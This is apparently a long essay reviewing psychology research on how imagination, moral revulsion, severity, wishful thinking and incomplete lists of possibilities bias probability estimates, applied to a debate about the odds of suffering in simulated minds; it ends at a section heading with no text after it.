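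### Imagining elections, arrests and awkward meetings

In other experiments, participants imagined the event themselves. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who had imagined Carter's victory rated him more likely to win than students who had imagined Ford's. This difference doesn't show how much each group's expectations had changed.

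Carroll then asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted, even though the two predictions should have moved together. Some students in each experiment also had to explain the event they had imagined, which made no difference. Carroll took this as evidence that picturing an event is enough to make it seem more likely, without working out its causes.

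In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. They also had some homeowners imagine enjoying cable television and gave others information about it. Thomas, Hannula and Loftus (2007) report in *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour* that the homeowners who had imagined it were more likely to ask for a free trial week and eventually to subscribe.

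Participants in experiments like these may guess what the researcher hopes to find, as a student might after being asked to imagine Carter winning. Thomas and colleagues tried to rule this out in an experiment in which students imagined replacing caffeinated soft drinks with something else. They presented the imagining and the questions about soft drink consumption as unrelated studies, weeks apart and run by different people, and only 2 of the 48 students suspected a link. Reported consumption still fell from 9.0 to 4.9 drinks a week, compared with a fall from 8.5 to 8.0 among students who had imagined giving up cigarettes. But the students who had imagined changing drinks also misremembered their first answer, giving an average of 6.2 instead of 9.0, so the imagining may have altered what they reported more than what they drank. The experiment also measured habits rather than judged likelihood.

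People who worry about something picture it again and again. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, studied this repetition with 30 students at Boston University. Each student listed familiar people, places and objects, which the researchers combined at random. The student then had 12.5 seconds to imagine a positive, negative or neutral meeting with that person, in that place, involving that object. Each student imagined 90 meetings. A day later, they imagined half of them three more times. After a ten-minute break, they went through all 90 again and rated each for plausibility from 1 to 5.

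| Kind of event | Plausibility when imagined once that day | Plausibility when imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

Repetition made the emotional events seem more plausible, while the small rise for neutral events was not statistically significant. Negative events gained the most, but only because they started lowest. After four rounds, the students found unpleasant meetings about as plausible as neutral ones. Half of the students also estimated how much of their daily life over the next five years each kind of event would make up, and they put negative events at only 18%. If they were right, they should have kept rating negative events as less plausible than neutral ones.

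Ease of imagining cannot be the whole explanation, because neutral events also became much easier to imagine with repetition, rising from 3.04 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, without becoming reliably more plausible. Among the emotional events, students whose plausibility ratings rose most also reported larger increases in ease (r = 0.42), detail (r = 0.38) and especially arousal (r = 0.59). With only 30 people and correlational data, the researchers could not tell which of these mattered. *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors* summarises other research that suggests feeling plays a part. It reports that people with more vivid images of bad consequences gave higher estimates of risk, and that stress explained the connection.

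People's knowledge of their own lives also limits the effect. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) report that people believe more strongly in an imagined future event when it is consistent with that knowledge. A student with no interest in politics can picture being elected president in great detail and still not expect it.

### Symptoms that are easy or hard to imagine

If picturing an event makes it seem likelier, trying and failing to picture it might make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested both possibilities in one experiment. They invented an illness, Hyposcenia-B, and told students that it was becoming more common on campus. Some students read that it caused low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches, which almost everyone has had. Others read that it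 caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver, a condition few people can imagine having.

Within each version, some students only read the description, while others also tried to imagine having the illness. All of them then judged how likely they were to catch it. Students who imagined the aches and headaches rated their chances higher than those who only read about them. Trying to imagine the inflamed liver and disorientation lowered the estimates.

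This is the clearest laboratory case of one mechanism producing errors in both directions. It is also less open than Carroll's experiments to the objection that participants guessed the researcher's purpose. A student who took "imagine catching this disease" as a hint that it was common should have given a higher estimate whatever the symptoms were. Imagining the disease also gave students no new facts about how it spreads, so they had no good reason to revise their estimates either way.

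The two lists of symptoms differ in more than how easy they are to imagine, though. Students who picture a headache may remember how often they get headaches and conclude, fairly sensibly, that they are prone to this sort of illness. An inflamed liver also sounds like something that happens to older people. The students who only read the descriptions saw the same symptoms, so the contents of the lists can't explain the whole result. But imagining the symptoms may have made students think harder about them, in which case the difficulty of imagining them would not be what lowered the estimates.

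There seems to be no direct modern replication of the 1985 result. The closest study is *Ease of imagination, message framing, and physical activity messages*, in which 57 adults over 55 and 118 students imagined easy or hard symptoms of heart disease and diabetes before reading a message about exercise. It failed to reproduce an earlier finding about whether such messages should stress gains or losses. People who exercised least and had been given the hard symptoms had the worst attitudes to physical activity. But the study measured attitudes to exercise, not the perceived chance of getting ill, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 1985 result. The two-way effect was found with a good design but has rarely been repeated, and the doubts about felt ease count against its usual explanation.

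### Estimates of a real disease

Hyposcenia-B had no true infection rate to compare the students' estimates with, but COVID-19 had a measurable death rate, and hardly anyone had experience of the disease in 2020. Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,525 Americans that year for *Imagining the Future* and found large errors in both directions. People aged 18 to 30 put their own chance of dying if infected at a median of 2%, when it was about 0.01%. Those aged 69 and over gave a median of 1%, when theirs was about 4.7%.

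Bordalo and colleagues explain this by what people remember. People use similar experiences to imagine a new danger, so memories of illness make a COVID death easier to picture. Unrelated memories interfere with this, so on this account older people find it harder to picture dying of COVID because they have survived many troubles that were nothing like it. The survey partly fits this explanation. People who had recently been in hospital for something other than COVID put the death rate for the general population at 11.8% on average, while everyone else put it at 7.9%. In an experiment on the risk of a cyberattack, the researchers also prompted some people to recall particular experiences. This raised estimates more when the experience seemed similar to a cyberattack.

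Respondents who gave high estimates of the COVID death rate also tended to overestimate how many Americans have red hair. The third with the highest guesses about red hair put the death rate at 12.2%, compared with 7.0% for the third with the lowest. Red hair isn't frightening, so some people may overestimate anything rare that a researcher asks them about. A high estimate for a horrifying event is therefore weak evidence that horror, or a vivid mental picture, raised the estimate.

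Imagining an event can also help people judge risk more accurately if they are given the facts as well. In *Pairing facts with imagined consequences improves pandemic-related risk perception*, Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues (2021) first found among 303 people that perceived COVID risk was probably inaccurate. They then divided 735 other people into four groups, whose tasks Bates describes in *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*. One group imagined hosting a dinner party for named friends and relatives at which a guest coughed. The guest tested positive three days later, and the host had to phone everyone. Another group imagined the same events happening to a stranger. A third read about rabbits who fell ill from eating spoiled vegetables, and the fourth had no story.

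Participants next guessed the chance of meeting an infected person in local groups of 5 to 500 people, and the researchers used current county figures to tell them how far off they were. People who had overestimated the danger became more relaxed about most of 15 everyday activities, and people who had underestimated it became more cautious. The more the correct figure surprised them, the more they changed, and imagining a COVID scenario beforehand strengthened this effect. The change lasted one to three weeks and held up best among those who had imagined their own friends. The imagined dinner party always went wrong, so people can't have learned from it that they were too worried. They learned whether they were too worried or not worried enough from the county figures, and imagining a scenario seems to have helped them take those figures in.

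### A torture chamber and an unfamiliar program

These experiments were about illness, elections and other events on Earth, so applying them to simulated minds is an inference. In one description of simulated suffering, a copy of a human mind wakes in a virtual cell, where an operator hurts it. In another, a program that balances supply and demand on a power grid has no body and no memories of a life, but it enters a state of distress thousands of times a second whenever demand exceeds supply. Nobody intended this, and the engineers can't see it on their screens.

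If Sherman and colleagues' result applies here, people who picture the cell will think it more likely than people who only read about it, and people who try to picture the grid program's distress will think it less likely. Bordalo and colleagues' theory implies the same, because films and history provide plenty of material for imagining a torture chamber, but no one has a memory that resembles being a power-grid controller. Repeatedly thinking about the cell may add to the difference, as it did for the unpleasant meetings in Boston.

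The story about the cell is also a conjunction. It requires a humanlike mind in a computer, a virtual body that can feel pain, and somebody who wants to hurt it. Each requirement makes the story easier to picture but can only lower its probability. The vaguer claim that some program somewhere suffers must be at least as probable as the description of the cell or the grid controller, because it covers both and all similar cases.

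Shmi's complaint therefore fairly applies to people who think of sim torture as a dungeon with computers, much as they think of aliens as humans with odd foreheads. The complaint from the commenter with the deleted account fairly applies to people who dismiss suffering programs because they can't picture them. But a vivid image of torture chambers isn't evidence against them, nor is the difficulty of imagining a distressed grid controller evidence that one could exist. Sinclair and colleagues could correct both overestimates and underestimates because they had county infection figures, and nobody has such figures for sims.

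These effects are much smaller than the gap between Shmi's "tiny speck" and DanielLC's "100%". The earthquake multiplied the estimate for the flood by 1.4, the invasion of Poland multiplied the diplomatic estimate by 3.4, and four rounds of imagining moved the rating of an unpleasant meeting by half a point on a five-point scale. The young Americans who overestimated their COVID risk 200-fold show that people can be very wrong about an unfamiliar danger, but the survey doesn't show how much of that error came from what they pictured.

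## How the badness of an event changes whether it seems possible

A vivid picture can make an event seem more likely, whether the event is pleasant or horrible. Badness can also affect people's judgments by itself, in opposite directions. People who have to answer immediately often call an immoral act impossible, while people who estimate the chance of a harmful event sometimes give a higher figure when the harm is greater. Unlike probability neglect, both effects change how possible or likely people think the event is.

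### Immoral acts in a second and a half

The psychologist Jonathan Phillips studies how people decide what is possible. In a blog post, he describes a man called Josh, whose car breaks down on the way to the airport (Phillips, 2017). Josh could hail a taxi, which is ordinary, or try to fix the car by banging on it, which probably won't work. He could also sneak onto public transport, which is immoral, or sell his car for a ride, which is irrational. Only teleporting to the airport is physically impossible.

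Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, gave people stories like this one, covering 144 actions. Half of the participants had 1.5 seconds to say whether each action was possible, and the other half had time to think. The deadline forces people to give the answer that comes to mind before they start to reason.

Almost everyone called the ordinary actions possible, with or without time to think. Phillips's summary, *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (2017), reports that people rarely called immoral or irrational actions impossible when they had time to think, but did so almost 40% of the time under the deadline. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives higher figures for immoral actions, a quarter with time to think and as many as half without. Part of the difference may be because Phillips's figures include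 irrational actions, for which the effect was weaker.

Phillips thinks this error is often useful. Josh would miss his flight if he considered every option, so he starts with the few that are likely to work and worth doing. Fiery Cushman adds that people may find it easier to behave well if they never treat the bad option as an option. But the same shortcut will mislead someone who wants to know what people with worse motives might do.

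Some of the hurried answers could be guesses. People guessing at random would call half of the immoral actions impossible, but they would also call half of the ordinary actions impossible, and hurrying hardly changed the answers about ordinary actions. Acierno, Mischel and Phillips (2022) examined this objection in *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, a larger study with 240 actions. In one of its 12 stories, Emily is about to serve a birthday cake to her son's class when she realises that it contains nuts, to which one child is allergic. She could serve ice cream instead, lie that the cake is nut-free, or zap the nuts out of it.

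Among the 192 people who judged what was possible, being hurried again made them more likely to call immoral and irrational actions impossible. It also made them more likely to call physically impossible actions possible, so they weren't just saying "no" to everything. Guessing could explain both changes, however, because it moves the share of "possible" answers towards half for every kind of action.

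Better evidence against guessing comes from another 584 people, who each answered one of five moral questions about the same actions, such as whether an action was acceptable or whether Emily should do it. Guessing would have made the answers to different questions less alike. But for immoral actions, the average correlation between the answers to any two questions was 0.83 when people answered quickly and 0.23 when they answered slowly. Quick answers about possibility also agreed more closely with quick moral answers than with slow ones. People in a hurry seem to apply a single rough test of whether an action is out of bounds, whichever question they are asked. They were also less willing than people who answered slowly to call a merely improbable action permissible, such as discovering a nut-free cake in the house.

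Watkins and Brandt (2019) independently replicated the original finding in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the study's plan before they collected any data. The size of the effect varied with how immoral the action was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. They also expected a war setting to change people's answers, since the rules of war permit killing enemy fighters but not civilians. The setting did not change answers as predicted, so it remains unclear how far these quick answers follow the moral rules of a particular situation.

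### Children who say that nobody can lie

Young children call immoral acts impossible even when nobody hurries them. Shtulman and Phillips (2018), in *Differentiating "could" from "should"*, interviewed 80 children and 101 adults about problems and ways of responding to them. In one problem, Melissa doesn't want to go to school. She might lie to her mother that the school is closed, wear her pyjamas to school to feel happier, get her mother to come to all her classes, or snap her fingers and make it Saturday. The table shows how often people said each kind of event could happen in real life.

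| Kind of event | Children under 6 | Children of 6 to 10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immoral | 53% | 89% | 96% |
| Unconventional | 56% | 91% | 97% |
| Improbable | 53% | 79% | 83% |
| Physically impossible | 31% | 14% | 2% |

Shtulman and Phillips found the same result when they asked another 74 children whether an event would take magic, which makes it less likely that the youngest children had misunderstood the original question as one about what usually happens. Immorality may not be the main reason for their answers, because the children under 6 rejected lying about as often as wearing pyjamas to school or bringing a parent along.

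Inexperience can't explain these answers either, as many of the children must have told lies themselves. Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026) review several theories in *Denying the possible* and find that none accounts for all the evidence. One theory, which closely resembles the charge of failure of imagination, holds that children try to think of circumstances in which an event could happen and call it impossible if they can't think of any. But when researchers asked 6- and 7-year-olds how somebody could come to own a peacock, some suggested buying one at a pet shop, and the children still overwhelmingly denied that such things could happen. They may only have been explaining how it would happen in a story, but thinking of a way for an event to happen did not make them accept that it could.

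Hearing about a similar event that had already happened helped more. Children were more likely to accept that a person could keep a zebra after hearing about someone with a pet elephant. Explaining how a juicer turns apples into juice did not convince them that cauliflower juice was possible, but the same explanation using pickles made them more willing to accept it.

Adults may rely on precedents too. Most people agree that a human could live to 120 but not to 200, although few know of a biological fact that sets the limit. They probably know that somebody has lived well past 100 and that nobody has come close to 200. This habit works badly for new technology, because the first case of anything has no precedent. A person may therefore reject the idea of programs that suffer even after hearing a reasonable account of how they could arise.

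### What a person could do and how often people do it

Participants in these experiments judged whether somebody could do something, which reveals little about how often they think people do it. A participant can agree that Emily could lie about the cake and still think that only one parent in a thousand would. The closest that research on children has come to measuring this is asking 4- to 7-year-olds whether anyone had ever cheated in a game, and a single case is enough for a yes. The children said yes less often than for ordinary events but more often than for improbable ones, such as eating pickle-flavoured ice cream.

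In adults, the effect also shrinks when people have time to think, and the people arguing about tortured sims had as much time as they wanted. A hasty first answer could still matter if they never went back to it. Goulding and colleagues describe a theory that people reflect on whether something is possible only when they feel unsure. On this theory, someone who feels certain that no engineer would torture a program has no reason to consider how many engineers there will be. But researchers developed the theory to explain children's answers and haven't tested it on scenarios like this one.

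Moral revulsion can make an event seem impossible only when the event is something a person would do. It might lead someone to dismiss the torturer in the virtual cell, but it gives no reason to dismiss the power-grid program, whose suffering nobody intends. For the cell, revulsion tends to lower estimates of the odds, while vividness tends to raise them.

### When greater harm brings a higher estimate

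In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) tested whether the severity of an event changes people's estimates of its probability. They showed participants a display of the true probability and varied how bad the event was. People gave higher estimates when the event was extremely bad than when it was closer to neutral. The display was equally clear in both cases, so the difference is hard to attribute to memories of similar events or missing information.

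Harris and colleagues explain the result by the unequal costs of different errors. Consider an engineer who estimates the chance that a dam will fail. An estimate that is too low may drown a village, while one that is too high wastes some concrete. Let a be the cost of each percentage point by which the estimate is too low, and b the cost of each point by which it is too high. Raising the estimate slightly helps if the true chance is above it and hurts if the true chance is below it. Let F be the engineer's probability that the true chance is below the estimate. Raising the estimate stops being worthwhile when

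a(1 − F) = bF, which gives F = a/(a + b).

Suppose the engineer thinks the true chance could be anything from 0% to 20%, with every value equally likely. If both errors are equally bad, F is one half and the best estimate is 10%. If an estimate that is too low is nine times as bad as one that is too high, F is 0.9 and the best estimate is 18%, even though the engineer's beliefs about the dam are the same.

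If this explanation is right, a higher estimate for a worse event can be a sensible precaution. It becomes an error if someone else reads the 18% as the engineer's best guess, or if the engineer forgets that it already includes a margin and adds another when deciding how much concrete to buy. The decision weights in the Basel drug experiments may include a similar margin, so they don't show how likely the students thought the side effects were.

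The explanation also predicts that severity raises estimates only when people can influence the event, since a margin of safety is useless otherwise. Consistent with this, extremely bad events seemed more likely in the experiments when human action could influence them. In four studies with the same kind of display, making a good outcome better did not change the estimates.

Severe outcomes may also take up more of people's attention. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that a mind with time to consider only a few outcomes should favour extreme ones as well as probable ones. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening and is 100 times as extreme as the uneventful outcome, which has a 98% chance. If the mind multiplied probability by extremity, it would give the disaster a weight of 2 and the uneventful outcome 0.98, so it would think of the disaster about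 two thirds of the time. This strategy overstates extreme outcomes, but it makes estimates vary less from one attempt to the next and can improve decisions overall.

But anyone who mistakes how often the disaster comes to mind for how often it happens will badly overestimate its probability. With 3^^^3 victims, the scenario would dominate a person's thoughts at almost any probability that can be written in ordinary notation. That would fit Shmi's description of people who can't get past the horror, but nobody has tested the theory on numbers this large.

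### The weak evidence for wishful thinking

Wishful thinking is judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one dreads it, so it would lower estimates of bad events. Researchers usually reserve the term for outcomes that the person can't influence. Experimenters have had trouble producing the effect, even though the idea is very familiar.

In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu described their failures to find that people judge an outcome more likely because they want it. They showed people a two-colour grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked for the probability of drawing one of the colours at random. People gave no higher probability when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. Bar-Hillel and Budescu also promised some people a prize if the Dow Jones share index moved by more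 than 20 points in a week and others a prize if it didn't. Those hoping for a big move did not judge it more likely than the others did.

In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed the experiments on this question, described nine ways a wish might affect a prediction, and argued that psychologists needed to pay more attention to such mechanisms. A wish can also make people less optimistic, as when a student who badly wants to pass an exam prepares for bad news. In *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, Krizan and Windschitl (2009) point out that wishes affect yes-or-no predictions differently from estimates of likelihood. In card games, people often predict that the next card will be the one that pays them, but wanting the card has much less effect on the probability they give it.

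This difference makes sense when the odds are close to even. Someone who privately believes the chance is 50% but must answer yes or no can choose the hopeful answer without making themselves less likely to be right. Someone who confidently predicts that sims will never suffer may likewise be expressing a hope more than an estimate.

Football fans provide some of the better evidence that wishes influence beliefs. Massey et al. (2011) collected weekly predictions from NFL fans during the 2008 season. The fans stayed too optimistic about their own teams all season, even though they saw the results every week and could earn money for accurate predictions.

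Jan Engelmann, Joël van der Weele and colleagues thought that earlier experiments had found so little wishful thinking because they focused on pleasant outcomes, such as winning a lottery. In their study, described by Neuroscience News, people briefly saw patterns and had to identify them. Some patterns meant a possible electric shock or loss of money. Participants recognised these patterns less often and tended to see a harmless one instead. Making the patterns clearer reduced the error.

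These participants underestimated a threat, while those in the experiments by Harris and colleagues overestimated one. The difference may depend on whether people can control the outcome. A person who can still prevent a disaster benefits from taking it seriously, but a person who can only wait for a shock gains some comfort from not expecting it. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differed in many other ways, including whether the threat was real or imagined.

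Joachim Vosgerau (2010) offers another explanation for the mixed results. In four experiments, he found that people judged an outcome more likely when they had a stake in it, whether they hoped for it or feared it. He argues that the stake makes people tense or excited, and that they mistake this arousal for a sign that the event is likely. If he is right, caring about an outcome can make people either optimistic or pessimistic, and neither is the norm. Someone who cares about the fate of sims might overestimate both the odds that they will be tortured and the odds that they will be euphoric.

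### Accusations of bias in the debate about s-risks

Shmi thought that horror made people take sim torture too seriously. By contrast, *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, argues that optimism bias and wishful thinking lead people to underestimate how much suffering the future may contain. Hardly anyone wants the future to contain vast suffering, so on this view people too readily believe that it won't.

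The pattern experiment supports them, especially because the error was larger when the evidence was unclear, and evidence about the far future is very unclear. The studies by Bar-Hillel and Budescu count against them. Optimism bias also usually refers to people's expectations for their own lives. Since Neil Weinstein's work in 1980, the standard evidence for it has been that most people think they are less likely than their peers to suffer misfortunes such as serious illness.

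Even the evidence that people are optimistic about their own risks is less clear than it looks. If 5 people in 100 carry a gene that always causes a certain disease and the other 95 can't get it, the average risk is 5%. If everybody knows their own status, 95 people will correctly report that their risk is below average, and a researcher who averages all 100 answers will find "optimism" although nobody has made a mistake. People also aren't always optimistic about themselves. Young Americans, for example, overestimated their risk of dying from COVID-19. And even when people do expect to avoid illness, we can't infer much from that about their beliefs on minds that may exist in a thousand years.

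Some people who no longer believe in a serious risk also blame bias for their earlier belief. One writer who had believed in serious risks from AI came to think that bias had produced the belief. This account deserves some weight because the writer knows how the belief developed and has little to gain from admitting a mistake. But people can't reliably identify the causes of their own beliefs, and someone who has just abandoned an opinion will naturally look for a flaw in how they reached it. A person who had moved from indifference to alarm could just as sincerely blame their earlier indifference on years of wishful thinking.

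Even a correct diagnosis doesn't reveal the probability. Suppose that a listener gives some scenario a 30% chance and then learns that a thoughtful friend believes in it. If this friend believes 80% of true scenarios and 20% of false ones, the listener should raise the estimate to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%.

Now suppose the listener learns that the friend is so anxious that they would have believed in the scenario whether or not it was true. The friend's opinion is then not evidence either way, so the listener's estimate returns to 30%. It doesn't fall to zero, because the friend's anxiety isn't evidence against the scenario. Similarly, if a cheerful friend would have dismissed the scenario regardless, the listener can disregard the dismissal but has no reason to think the scenario is more likely than they did before hearing it.

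A critic who wants to correct an estimate for bias, rather than ignore it, has to know how large the bias is. If wishful thinking had halved somebody's odds, doubling them would correct the estimate. No experiment gives such a factor for s-risks. Hope may also lower a person's estimate while caution raises it, so even the direction of the correction is uncertain. Althaus and Gloor could be right that most people are too hopeful, and the former believer could be right about their own anxiety, whether the probability of vast suffering is one in ten or one in a billion.

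## Why possibilities nobody lists receive too little probability

An incomplete list of possibilities can cause both kinds of failure of imagination, even in people who feel no fear or hope. Someone who has thought of a few possibilities should set aside some probability for a residual category of "everything else", but people usually set aside too little.

### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and each cause into more specific ones. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how often a technology will fail when it is too new to have a long record, as nuclear power was in the 1970s. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when a large part of a fault tree is missing.

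The experiment used a tree diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups did the same with trees that lacked three of the named branches. Their instructions warned that the categories probably didn't cover everything.

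A student who allowed for the missing branches would have moved all of those branches' probability to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how much of it students and professional mechanics actually moved. The table's figures for how much they should have moved come from the answers of 93 students and 13 mechanics who saw the full tree.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | Share due to "other" | Share it got |
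|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

In the group of 29 students, 39 percentage points should have moved to "other", but only about 6 did. The students assigned the rest to the branches still listed. For example, they attributed 43% of the failures to the battery instead of 26%, although they had learned nothing new about batteries. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause.

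The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share and the students with the same tree moved 16%, but the groups of mechanics were too small to measure the difference well. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject still made the error, but a smaller one.

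These comparisons show that people's answers depend on the list they see, but none used records of real breakdowns, so they don't show that the longer list gives the right answer. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a cause seemed more important when its branch was split in two, so a detailed tree can also mislead people.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the shortfall. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which problems belong under which branch, or trust the diagram to include everything important. A student who knows little about cars would be reasonable to trust the diagram, so some of the shortfall may not be a failure of imagination.

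People may also start by giving every category on the list an equal share and then adjust too little. "All other problems" would start at 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, a rise of 11 points however important the missing branches are. The actual rises were 6, 15 and 16 points. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) describes a recent replication of the main experiments on equal shares, in which Ding and Feldman tested 603 Americans. Grouping the possibilities differently changed people's estimates in most of the scenarios, but the effects were generally weaker than in the original experiments, and two of the eleven effects were indistinguishable from zero. The replication supports the equal-share idea but doesn't directly retest the fault trees.

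### Support theory and "none of the above"

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. If H is the description someone is judging and A is the alternative, the judged probability of H is

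P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

The theory's main rule is about unpacking, which means replacing a general description with a list of the ways the event could happen. If H₁ and H₂ are separate cases that together make up H, then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

Unpacking H therefore tends to raise the judged probability of H, while unpacking A tends to lower the judged probability of H. In probability theory, neither should change the probability, because the list covers the same cases as the general description. Unpacking can remind people of cases they had forgotten and draw their attention to cases they already knew about.

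Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found both effects among doctors. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. All the doctors knew the patient had only one condition, so their answers had to add up to 100%.

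With the short list, doctors gave "none of the above" a probability of 50% on average. With the long list, they gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although these covered the same diseases as "none of the above" on the short list. The probability they gave gastroenteritis fell from 31% with the short list to 16% with the long one, so their judgment of one disease depended heavily on whether the list named the alternatives.

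In another experiment, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of only one outcome.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The four outcomes cover everything that can happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. The doctors almost certainly knew that patients may live for different lengths of time, but they seem to have paid more attention to the period in the question than to all the others together.

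Another result suggests that people don't simply overestimate whatever a researcher asks about. Half of a group of 149 medical students estimated the same man's chance of surviving his stay in hospital, and the other half estimated his chance of dying there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, close to the 100% that support theory predicts for two opposites. But the prediction doesn't always hold. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100% for such pairs.

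Unpacking can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache, and asked whether she needed a brain scan. One version of the story mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 20% of the students recommended a scan. The other version also mentioned four more serious conditions, and 32% did.

### When a longer list lowers the estimate

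Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that unpacking made no difference when the examples were typical and lowered estimates when they were atypical. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

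Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai summarise the explanation by Sloman's team in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. People who read "a disease" think of typical diseases, such as cancer and heart disease. People who read the longer description think mainly of its examples instead of the typical diseases. If the examples are weak, the estimate falls, even though "any other disease" still covers cancer.

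Hadjichristidis and colleagues then found, in four experiments with 1,115 people, that varied examples led to higher probability estimates than similar ones. One question was how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" in the next month. The version with similar examples named Warsaw, Budapest and Prague. Similar examples may keep people thinking about only one part of a category.

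Long lists can also lower estimates because they are complicated. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which unpacking an event, or listing the specific possibilities it includes, often made it seem less likely, especially when those details already came easily to mind. Redden and Frederick think people treat a simple description as a sign that an event is likely, and extra detail removes this sign.

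In 13 experiments by Karmarkar and Kupor, people also judged an outcome less likely when they saw a separate small probability for each route to it. For example, some people read that fleas infect 58% of people, while others read smaller figures for seven kinds of flea, which added up to 58%. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, repeated this experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. The effect was strong among people who didn't mention the 58% and absent among those who did. Some people had averaged the seven figures instead of adding them.

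### Two lists for the same future

Support theory predicts that two people with the same evidence can reach very different estimates of mass simulated suffering if they break different sides of the question into specific scenarios. With invented numbers, if a woman's support is 1 for "a future with mass simulated suffering" and 9 for "a future without it", her estimate is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

A friend then asks her how it could happen. Operators might torture sims on purpose, companies might run useful programs whose suffering nobody notices, or scientists might simulate the evolution of animals that feel pain. There might also be some other cause. If she gives these four possibilities support of 0.5, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.7, the total is 3, and her estimate rises to 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%.

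Suppose the friend had instead asked how the future could turn out without such suffering. Programs might be unable to feel anything, civilisation might collapse before it can run many sims, people might have no use for sims, laws might protect sims, or something else might prevent the suffering. If these five entries get support of 9, 6, 4, 5 and 3, the total is 27, and her estimate falls to 1 / (1 + 27), or 3.6%.

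| What she unpacks | Support for mass suffering | Support for a future without it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Only the routes to suffering | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Only the routes to a future without it | 1 | 27 | 3.6% |
| Both sides | 3 | 27 | 10% |

One estimate is seven times the other, although the woman has learned nothing new about computers, companies or laws. Her estimate returns to 10% when she unpacks both sides only because each list tripled the support for its side. A longer list on one side would have produced a different estimate, and nothing in the procedure shows that 10% is correct.

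She would have good reason to raise her original 10% if it left out a real route because she had never thought of useful programs that suffer unnoticed, but not if she had already allowed for them and her friend merely made her name them. People often can't tell which has happened, since both feel like realising that something is more likely than it seemed.

The experiments on untypical examples suggest that a badly chosen list could also backfire. A reader who sees "suffering in a power-grid controller, a weather model or any other program" may think only of power grids and weather, and find the idea less likely than before. If a list gives each of thirty routes a probability of 1%, some readers might conclude that the total is about 1%.

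### Arthur C. Clarke, the 9/11 Commission and hindsight

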